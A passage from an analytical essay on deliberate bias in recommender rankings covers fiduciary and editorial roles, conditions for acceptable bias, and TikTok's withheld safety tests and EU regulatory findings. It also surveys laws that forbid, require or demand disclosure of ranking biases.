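The promise is fairly loose, however. A friend who recommends a novel can pick something unlike the reader's usual books without breaking a promise. Similarly, a service can vary a list for the user's sake and remain consistent with the heading. It can also favour a new artist over a famous one when both songs suit her equally well, because she still gets a song that the service has good reason to think she'll like. The heading becomes false when the service knowingly gives her something worse to benefit someone else.

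A platform can often solve the problem by changing the list's title. Titles like "New artists this week" and "Made in Wales" don't imply a personal selection, and a listener who opens such a list knows roughly what she is getting.

### Some order is unavoidable

Defenders of deliberate bias often reply that a platform can't avoid influencing people, because a list has to begin with something and even alphabetical order favours somebody. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to influence as such. It also justifies giving the platform some freedom when two items are about equally suitable, since the platform has to break the tie.

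The reply doesn't justify any particular order, though. A judge has to decide the case, but that doesn't excuse taking a bribe. The three tracks used earlier have relevance of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. The service must put one of them first, and a fairly modest reason could justify choosing the second, but it needs a much better reason to choose the third. It also doesn't have to hide its reasons or study each listener's weak moments to put a track first.

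### Adviser, shopkeeper or editor?

How much bias is acceptable depends partly on the recommender's role. The independent-advice benchmark described earlier treats it as an adviser. Many human advisers, such as doctors and lawyers, are fiduciaries, meaning others trust them with something valuable and they must act in those people's interests.

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Balkin argued that the law could treat some online services similarly because people trust them with sensitive information. These "information fiduciaries" would have a duty not to use that information against their users, even if they had not promised this in a contract. The duties would depend on the service, the trust it invites and the dependence it creates, so Facebook's could differ from a psychotherapist's. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) lists duties of confidentiality,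 care and loyalty, and adds that companies should let regulators inspect their algorithms.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the fiduciary model suits dominant platforms. They point out that Facebook's directors already have duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Advertisers pay the company, so it has little reason to put users first. Facebook also provides access to a communications network, whereas doctors and lawyers give expert, individual judgements. Clients normally understand their relationship with a professional, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests. Khan and Pozen's broader worry is that fiduciary duties would distract lawmakers from the platforms' market power and business model.

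Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that a duty to users would not conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. American corporate law requires directors to seek profit within the law, so if a company had a legal duty to its users, a director who deliberately ignored it could be personally liable, even if the breach was profitable. Tuch adds that fiduciary duties are useful partly because they restrain people who are strongly tempted to act selfishly, and that financial regulation already imposes such duties on firms with conflicts of interest.

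Tuch's reply is convincing about what directors could legally do, but less so about whether anyone could enforce the duty, since outsiders can rarely tell why an item ranks where it does. Tuch also accepts that supporters need to be more specific about the duties. Balkin agrees with Khan and Pozen that fiduciary duties can't replace competition law.

Khan and Pozen's point about expertise is weaker for recommenders than for a communications network. A feed that selects ten videos for one person does make an individual judgement, and it needs information about her to make it. But the dispute leaves open how much loyalty would demand. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) defines loyalty as not subordinating the beneficiary's interests to one's own or to anyone else's. On a strict reading, a ranking could never give up any relevance to help a musician. Balkin's duty not to use information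 against the user is less demanding, and would probably let a service play a slightly less suitable song by a new artist, because hearing a good song is hardly against the listener's interests.

The shopkeeper's role is much less restrictive. A shopkeeper may put the most profitable jam by the till, and customers expect that. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that recommendation services similarly seem at first to be independent businesses that may recommend whatever they like, but that their choices still raise ethical questions. The analogy is also imperfect because a shop looks the same to every customer, whereas a recommender uses data about each customer to choose what she sees, often with a message saying that this is for her benefit.

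An editor chooses what deserves attention, and readers may want to be surprised. A newspaper can put a foreign war on the front page even if more people would click on football. It can also have political opinions, which most of its readers know about. An editor's role suits a hand-picked playlist such as Spotify's New Music Friday. It suits a personalised feed less well, because critics can't inspect millions of different feeds as they can a newspaper's front page.

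One app can combine all three roles. A personal mix resembles advice, a hand-picked playlist is edited, and a shelf of sponsored albums is a shop window. Problems arise mainly when the platform relies on the trust users place in one role while taking the freedom allowed in another, for example by selling places in a personal mix. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes separating the roles in AI shopping. A general assistant would stay on the buyer's side, and brands that want to persuade her would use a separate, openly commercial agent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly argues that a conversational agent with a conflict of interest should disclose it, remove it or decline to serve the user.

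### Conditions for a permissible bias

The objections suggest five conditions that a deliberate bias should meet:

1. The platform could state its purpose openly to the people affected.
2. It tells users about the bias in a way that corrects what they would otherwise assume.
3. Users can turn the bias off or get what they want in another way.
4. The benefit is large enough to justify what users, providers and others lose.
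5. The bias doesn't exploit anyone's weakness.

Companies already state many of their purposes. Bengani and colleagues, for example, collected the reasons companies give for adding variety. Critics can check a stated purpose, even though it isn't always the real one.

Disclosure can be general when the purpose of the bias is unsurprising. A platform that demotes scams should say so, but it needn't publish details that would help scammers avoid detection. It needn't let users opt out either, because the people the demotion protects include future victims. Paid promotion needs a label on the item itself, since a sentence on a help page won't change what a listener assumes while the song is playing.

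A way to opt out is useful only if it works and people can find it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), researchers created TikTok accounts that watched every video the feed offered on cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied the accounts to compare different behaviour from the same starting point. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything and others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested". Both reduced unwanted content, and marking videos usually worked better. But users can reach the "Not Interested" button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video, so many may not know it exists.

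When some of the accounts started watching videos on the topic again, it often dominated their feeds again. This happened more with cooking and fitness than with betting. The result is hard to judge because the accounts watched every such video they saw, and a person who did that with cooking might well want more. But for someone trying to avoid diet videos, watching them for one evening could undo a lot of effort.

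Letting users opt out can also conflict with a public good, as with the listeners who would each rather let others test new songs. A service could let them reduce the number of untested songs they hear but not refuse them all, provided the burden on each listener is small. The ban on exploiting weakness shouldn't have such exceptions. A betting app that targeted compulsive gamblers would wrong them even if it openly admitted to doing so.

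The loss has to be proportionate for each group, not just on average. In the earlier example of three tracks, putting the second track first easily passes this test, while putting the third first may not. The condition doesn't set an exact cut-off, but it requires the platform to measure the losses instead of assuming that nobody minds.

### Four cases

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of bias, assuming a careful platform in the first two.

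| Condition | Obscure items | Women musicians | Undisclosed payment | Undisclosed political promotion by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose could be public | Yes | Yes, though some will disagree with it | Yes, but much of the effect may depend on silence | Yes, but much of the effect may depend on silence |
| Disclosure | Easy | Easy for the rule, awkward for single songs | None | None |
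| Way out | Easy to offer | Easy to offer | Users don't know they need one | Users don't know they need one |
| Cost in proportion | If the items suit the user | If the boost is modest | Users can't judge | Very doubtful |
| No exploiting of weakness | Yes | Yes | Takes advantage of trust | Takes advantage of trust |

Promoting obscure items is the easiest of these to defend. Klimashevskaia and colleagues observe that raising novelty can also reduce popularity bias, and that researchers usually try to raise it without losing accuracy. A service could say "includes new artists" above the list and stop boosting a song once enough people have skipped it. But some songs are obscure because few people like them. And if the service picks obscure songs because they are cheap, "includes new artists" conceals the main reason for the choice, even if the playlist is the same.

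The service probably ought to promote obscure songs when both users and newcomers gain and the burden is trivial, as Golden and Danks conclude. If users lose slightly, the service may still owe newcomers a fair trial, though Golden and Danks's rule would forbid it.

Promoting women musicians is more disputed. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* cites research finding that recommenders amplify some groups of creators and overlook others, but adds that such findings don't show what good curation would be. A boost needs no special defence if it only corrects scores that are too low, but one that makes up for past disadvantage takes places in the ranking from men who did nothing wrong.

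The size of the boost matters a great deal. Spotify's editors seemed to give plays of women's songs about 10% extra weight. That would rank a woman's song with 92,000 expected plays above a man's with 100,000, since 92,000 × 1.1 = 101,200, but it would not do the same for a woman's song with 60,000. A listener could reasonably accept the first swap and object to a larger boost that produced the second. The service should explain the rule instead of tagging individual songs, because a tag might suggest that a singer is there only because she is a woman.

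If the service announces such a boost, people who oppose it can argue against it, but listeners can't object to a payment they don't know about. Balkin, in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, warns that a company's advice can be "inconspicuously warped" by its relationships with people who have money. Such an undisclosed payment breaks the promise implied by "recommended for you" and is manipulative on the hidden-influence account, even if the song is excellent.

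Suppose 5% of listeners save a promoted song when it has no label and 3% save it when it is marked as sponsored. Some of the difference may come from people who avoid all advertising and would have enjoyed the song. But some of it probably comes from people who mistook the unlabeled promotion for honest advice, and the service has no right to profit from their mistake. A clear label turns the promotion into ordinary advertising, which is much easier to justify.

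Balkin gives the same warning about companies' own ideologies. An owner who secretly ranks posts supporting a favoured candidate higher in everyone's feed misleads users about why they are seeing those posts. This also harms people who never use the platform but have to live with the election result. The experiments on political feeds described earlier found only small changes in attitudes, so one owner's influence might be modest. But a small effect could still matter in a close election, and the other candidate could not respond to influence that nobody had noticed.

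The owner might say that the bias serves a public good because the favoured party would be better for the country. An owner who favoured any other party could say the same, so sincerity isn't enough to justify the bias. Demoting scams is different because people who disagree about nearly everything else can accept the reason for it.

An openly partisan feed can be defended on similar grounds to a newspaper that promotes its owner's politics. If a small site openly favours conservative or socialist posts, those who join know what they are getting, and others can go elsewhere. The defence is much weaker for a network that people feel unable to leave because their friends, customers or voters are there. Disclosure would end the deception on such a network, but opponents of the owner's party would still have to reach the public through a feed biased against them.

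## What do regulators and courts say about adding or withholding ranking bias?

Breaking up runs of similar videos in a feed is a deliberate bias, because it departs from what users seem to want. Golden and Danks asked whether TikTok had a duty to add such a bias. In 2026, American politicians and prosecutors accused the company of wronging users by not adding one.

### The users TikTok held back

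In the tests it announced in December 2021, TikTok tried to interrupt runs of videos about sadness, breakups and extreme dieting, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026).

TikTok kept about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version of its feed without announcing it. Bloomberg reported this in August 2026, citing a confidential company document. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document's explanation, which describes "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core measures. TikTok ran the test for up to a year to learn whether the safer feed was less "sticky", or less good at bringing people back, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc,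 2026).

The document is an internal review from March 2023. It examines the account of a 16-year-old boy in New York State who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly assigned him to the holdout group on January 25, 2022. In his last two weeks he saw 7,563 videos, about 540 a day. The reviewers found themes such as sadness or personal struggles in 73% of them, and almost 10% broke TikTok's rules. They wrote that the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

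These figures describe what the boy saw, but they can't establish why he died, and nobody knows what the newer version would have shown him. The roughly 750 videos that broke the rules also suggest a separate failure, because TikTok's moderators should have kept them out of everyone's feed.

On August 19, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions with a September 1 deadline (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that testing whether a safety measure works is common practice, but objected to testing its effect on engagement and to including minors. They asked for the results of the comparison, and whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand or had ever dropped a safety feature because it reduced engagement. The letter relies on Bloomberg's reporting, so it isn't independent evidence of what happened. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the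 safety and well-being of users" and kept investing in detecting and removing harmful content.

### Controls that allegedly did nothing

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024, and a judge unsealed new allegations in the case in October 2026. They concern Algo Refresh, a control that is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. According to the complaint, in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who turned the control on, including teenagers, a version that did nothing. It then compared them with users of the working version to see how long each group stayed and how advertising revenue changed.

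*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports James's allegation that a TikTok product manager objected in writing that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". James also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users it was a reset.

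TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during a test, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. It added that it regularly tests new features, as most companies do. In September 2026, TikTok settled a similar case in Alabama for up to $300 million and agreed to change how the app works for teenagers there. The settlement is not a court finding that the claims were true, and New York's case was still pending in October.

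### When is a holdout group defensible?

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give a new drug to some patients and not to others. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better for the patient. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group, so a doctor with a private hunch may still take part in a trial. If the experts already agree that the new drug is better, patients on the old one get worse treatment for the sake of data.

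TikTok could have been uncertain in this sense, since well-meant changes sometimes backfire. In the experiment on another video platform described earlier, a tiny change to the feed was followed by a marked rise in use at night. Breaking up a run of sad videos might also take away clips that comfort someone who is grieving. But according to Bloomberg, TikTok was asking whether a safer feed would bring fewer people back, which is a question about the company's interests. A hospital couldn't withhold a drug it expected to work to find out whether healthier patients spend less at its pharmacy.

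*A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary on the case, notes that companies often try a new feature on a small group first. TikTok gave this one to 90% of users, which suggests that it already thought the feature was an improvement. This is plausible but not conclusive, because an experimenter who wanted as few people as possible to miss out would also choose a small holdout group.

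The group was a small proportion of users but still a large number of people. Suppose 60% of users open the app on a given day. Chance would typically move the measured share by about 0.13 percentage points in a holdout group of 150,000 people, and by about 0.013 points in a group of 15 million. TikTok therefore held back a hundred times as many people for an estimate ten times as precise. Such precision is valuable to a company whose revenue depends on daily use. It would also help detect a rare harm, and a large group would be easier to defend if that had been the purpose.

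Once TikTok had a version of its feed that it believed was safer and could switch on for everyone at little cost, it needed a reason to keep that version from anyone. A defender could point out that everybody had the old feed before the change. If TikTok had never built the safer version, all 150 million American users would have been in the same position as the 15 million, with no experiment to condemn. Punishing such tests could also lead companies to release safety features untested, or not to build them. These are good reasons to allow testing, but they don't justify every test.

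Medical trials also have safeguards. Patients consent, children take part only under stricter rules, and an independent committee can stop a trial if one group is clearly doing worse. A platform can hardly ask users to consent to every ranking change, and harmless changes don't require consent. When a test withholds protection from harm, the platform could at least exclude minors, measure the harm as well as engagement, and end the test for anyone whose feed fills up with the harmful content. TikTok's holdout group included minors, and the boy's account kept receiving such videos until he died.

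If New York's account is right, the controls that did nothing are harder to defend than the holdout group. Someone who presses a button to reset her feed has asked for a reset, unlike a patient in a drug trial, who has agreed that she might receive a placebo. The company may be unsure whether resets help people in general, but that does not justify pretending to have done what she asked.

### The European Commission on "rabbit holes"

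On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's ordinary For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms' duties. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it she gets, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

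The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). The Commission thinks TikTok did neither adequately. The second duty depends on the first, because a company that hasn't measured how long harmful runs last can't tell whether its remedy shortens them.

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) finds that TikTok acknowledges the danger of repeated exposure in its risk report for 2025, but gives one overall rating to a broad group of risks that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. TikTok rated that group "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, and supported the lower rating by citing how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls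 dispersion, spaces out videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

The Commission judged three remedies ineffective:

- Dispersion doesn't sufficiently reduce how often the feed recommends similar videos.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- Marking videos "not interested" stops working after a while, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long someone watches than to her request to see less.

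The last of these is consistent with the test by Kaplan and colleagues described earlier, in which unwanted topics often returned once an account started watching them again.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports how officials say they reached these conclusions. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned about repetition, not content removal. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also means outside researchers can't yet check the results.

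The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and reply before any decision. If the final decision goes against it, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

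Dropping viewing time would change how TikTok predicts preference, so it isn't necessarily a deliberate bias. For the reasons given earlier, explicit requests may be better evidence of what a person wants than behaviour is. The change would probably work worst for people who watch a lot and never press a button, since the system would know little about them. It also wouldn't protect a teenager who says she wants more videos about fasting. To help her, TikTok would have to show her less of what she asks for, which is a deliberate bias. Doing the same to an adult would be more paternalistic.

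The demand for regular testing is hard to reconcile with the American accusations. TikTok can't show that dispersion shortens harmful runs without comparing it with an alternative. Regulators who want proof that safeguards work will therefore have to decide which comparisons a platform may run, on whom, and for how long.

This was the third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) criticised features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. Officials told Martin that the November case was the first in which EU regulators directly challenged engagement-based recommendation on a major social network.

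It also prepares the way for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The proposal would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform could meet this requirement by adding one survey answer with a tiny weight to its formula, unless the final text sets a minimum weight or bases compliance on results.

### Three ways the law treats bias

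Most other laws that affect rankings address specific biases rather than bias in general. They forbid some, require platforms to disclose others or offer an opt-out from them, and require a few.

| Rule | What it does | State |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) (EU) | Forbids the largest platforms to rank their own products above similar ones | In force |
| Employment discrimination law (EU and US) | Forbids most preferences by sex or race, with limited room for positive action | In force |
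| KIDS Act (EU) | Would forbid recommending to children on engagement alone | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 (EU) | Requires disclosure of the main ranking criteria and, on the largest platforms, a feed without profiling | In force |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Requires disclosure of payment for a higher place in search results | In force |
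| Audiovisual Media Services Directive (EU) | Requires video services to carry European works and make them prominent | In force |
| Online Streaming Act (Canada) | Lets the regulator require services to make Canadian programmes easier to find | Passed in 2023 |
| Public service news on video platforms (UK) | Would require more prominence for broadcasters such as the BBC | Consultation ran until August 31, 2026 |

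### Biases the law forbids

The clearest prohibition is the Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing, which applies to Amazon and other designated gatekeepers, such as Google's owner Alphabet and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Gatekeepers must also rank on "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" conditions, and Article 13 prohibits them from circumventing these rules through means such as page design.

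The Commission preliminarily found in March 2025 that Google Search breaks this rule by favouring Google's own services, such as those for shopping and flights. Before the Act, regulators had to bring such cases under general competition law, which requires evidence that the conduct could harm competition. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion on that basis in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in 2024. A specific ban spares regulators part of that argument, but they still have to show that the products are similar and that the platform favours its own, which is difficult for the reasons the Amazon studies revealed.

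The ban doesn't cover many other commercial biases. Franck and Peitz note that the Act "does not regulate recommendation power as such". A shop that promotes whichever independent seller pays the highest commission isn't favoring its own products, so the ban doesn't apply, although the requirement of fair conditions might still apply.

Discrimination law restricts biases between people, and it matters most where a ranking affects jobs. European law allows positive action, meaning measures that help an underrepresented sex, and four rulings of the EU's highest court show roughly how far it goes:

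- In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him.
- In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted, among other measures, guaranteed interview places for qualified women.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified candidate.

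None of these cases involved software, but with some care they can be applied to a list of candidates. Moving a woman up a recruiter's list is more like giving her an interview than giving her the job, since the recruiter still chooses. On that reading, the alternating lists of six applicants described earlier look fairly safe, because the men and women differ so little in relevance. The same lists would be much harder to defend if the women's relevance were close to zero.

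American law leaves less room for deliberate bias in ranking. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. It isn't clear whether the ranking in a recruiter's search counts as an employment test. If it did, the law could apply even to LinkedIn's use of gender to make its predictions more accurate, which isn't deliberate bias. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof when they sue for discrimination. A man who lost a place in the results because of a re-ranking rule could rely on that ruling.

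Yet the American government has required a platform to correct a ranking by sex and race. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing adverts showed them to some groups less than others, even when the advertiser hadn't asked for this. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. The agreement was due to end in June 2026.

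A playlist that gives women musicians extra weight probably faces fewer legal limits than a list of job candidates, at least in Europe, where the directive on equal treatment in goods and services doesn't cover media content. The arguments for and against such a boost are mainly ethical.

### Biases a platform must disclose or let users avoid

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others. The explanation goes in the terms and conditions, which few people read. It also describes the system in general, so a user can't learn from it why a particular video came first. Its main readers are likely to be journalists, researchers and regulators, who can check whether a platform's system works as described.

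Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This version needn't be chronological or neutral. For example, a platform could offer everyone in a country the same list of popular videos, which would avoid profiling but leave small creators worse off.

A user's choice of a feed without profiling also has to last. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep that feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching back to the personalised one. The judge treated the switching as a manipulative design that the Act forbids. Meta said it would appeal.

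EU consumer law bans outright any search results that don't clearly disclose payment for a higher rank. When lawmakers added the ban in 2019, they explained that sellers can also pay indirectly by accepting a higher commission, which is close to what artists do in Spotify's Discovery Mode. But the ban covers only results that answer a consumer's search, and Discovery Mode promotes songs that listeners haven't searched for. Listeners would have to rely on the more general rule against omitting information that people need to make a decision. American radio stations have had to announce payments for airplay since 1960, but that rule doesn't cover streaming services.

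### Biases the law requires

An EU directive requires on-demand video services to ensure that European works make up at least 30% of their catalogues and to give those works prominence. The share is easy to check, but prominence is much vaguer. The directive's preamble suggests a special section on the home page, a search filter or advertising campaigns. None of these changes anybody's personal ranking, so a service could comply and still recommend few European films.

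Canada's Online Streaming Act goes further in one respect, since it allows the regulator to make rules about how easily people can discover Canadian programmes. It also forbids the regulator to require a particular algorithm, so officials can set a result but must leave the method to the service, which knows its own system better. The drawback is that the service can choose whichever method reduces its income least, and a foreign artist who drops in the ranking may never find out how the service chose.

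The British government's proposal would require YouTube and TikTok to give more prominence to news coverage by the BBC and other public service broadcasters, particularly during elections and emergencies. Sood (2026), in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*, describes emails in which YouTube urged creators to oppose the proposal. The company warned that it might have to put certain broadcasters ahead of videos that people are more likely to watch, which would reduce creators' reach and make home pages feel less personal. The government was to decide after the consultation whether to legislate.

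YouTube is right that every place given to a broadcaster is taken from someone else, but the size of the loss depends on the rule. If a rule reserved one of the twenty videos on a home page for a public broadcaster during two weeks of major events a year, other creators would together lose 5% of places in those weeks and about 0.2% over the year. The loss would be almost nothing for a cooking channel, but independent news creators could lose far more because demand for their videos is highest in those weeks. YouTube's objection would be fully justified if the rule were permanent or covered half the page.

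When a story breaks, the company already gives extra prominence to news sources it considers authoritative, so both sides accept some departure from ranking by predicted preference. They disagree about who should choose the sources. A government that can name the trusted broadcasters could be tempted to leave out its critics, and a fixed list favours established organisations over new ones. An independent regulator with published criteria would reduce the risk that critics are excluded, but might not reduce the disadvantage to new organisations.

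### Free speech and curation in the United States

An American version of the British proposal would run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views. But the court sent both cases back without a final ruling on either law, because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered.

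The majority also did not decide whether the Constitution protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. A platform that promotes what it values may therefore have stronger constitutional protection than one that only follows clicks. An owner's secret political promotion, the hardest of the earlier cases to defend ethically, could be among the best protected legally. A law against using viewing time to rank posts might also be easier to defend in court than a law that required credible news. But nearly every large platform applies some standards of its own, so feeds that respond only to behaviour may be rare.

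Even American law leaves some room for mandatory prominence. In 1997 the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations. It accepted that Congress wanted to preserve free broadcast television and wasn't favouring a point of view. A rule that singled out trusted news would be harder to present as neutral between points of view.

Lower courts have since drawn different lessons from *Moody*. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to pursue part of a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, to whom the app had recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but the judges reasoned that this protection doesn't cover recommending if recommending is the platform's own speech. In September 2025 another appeals court refused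 to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents.

The same constitutional doubts have slowed Congress. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety and compulsive use. A Senate committee approved it on August 5, 2026, but in June the House had passed its own bill, which omitted that duty because of concerns about free speech. (The House bill, also known as the KIDS Act, is unrelated to the European proposal.) In *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, Reddick (2026) judged in August that the Senate's bill was unlikely to become law that session.

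New York's case against TikTok partly avoids the constitutional problem. James can argue that TikTok told users that safety came first and that a button would reset their recommendations, while knowing that this was untrue for some of them. She can do so without persuading a court that the state may decide how a feed ranks videos. The First Amendment gives little protection to a company that misleads its customers about its product. But such a claim covers only what a platform has promised, so a company that promised nothing about repetitive feeds would face less liability.
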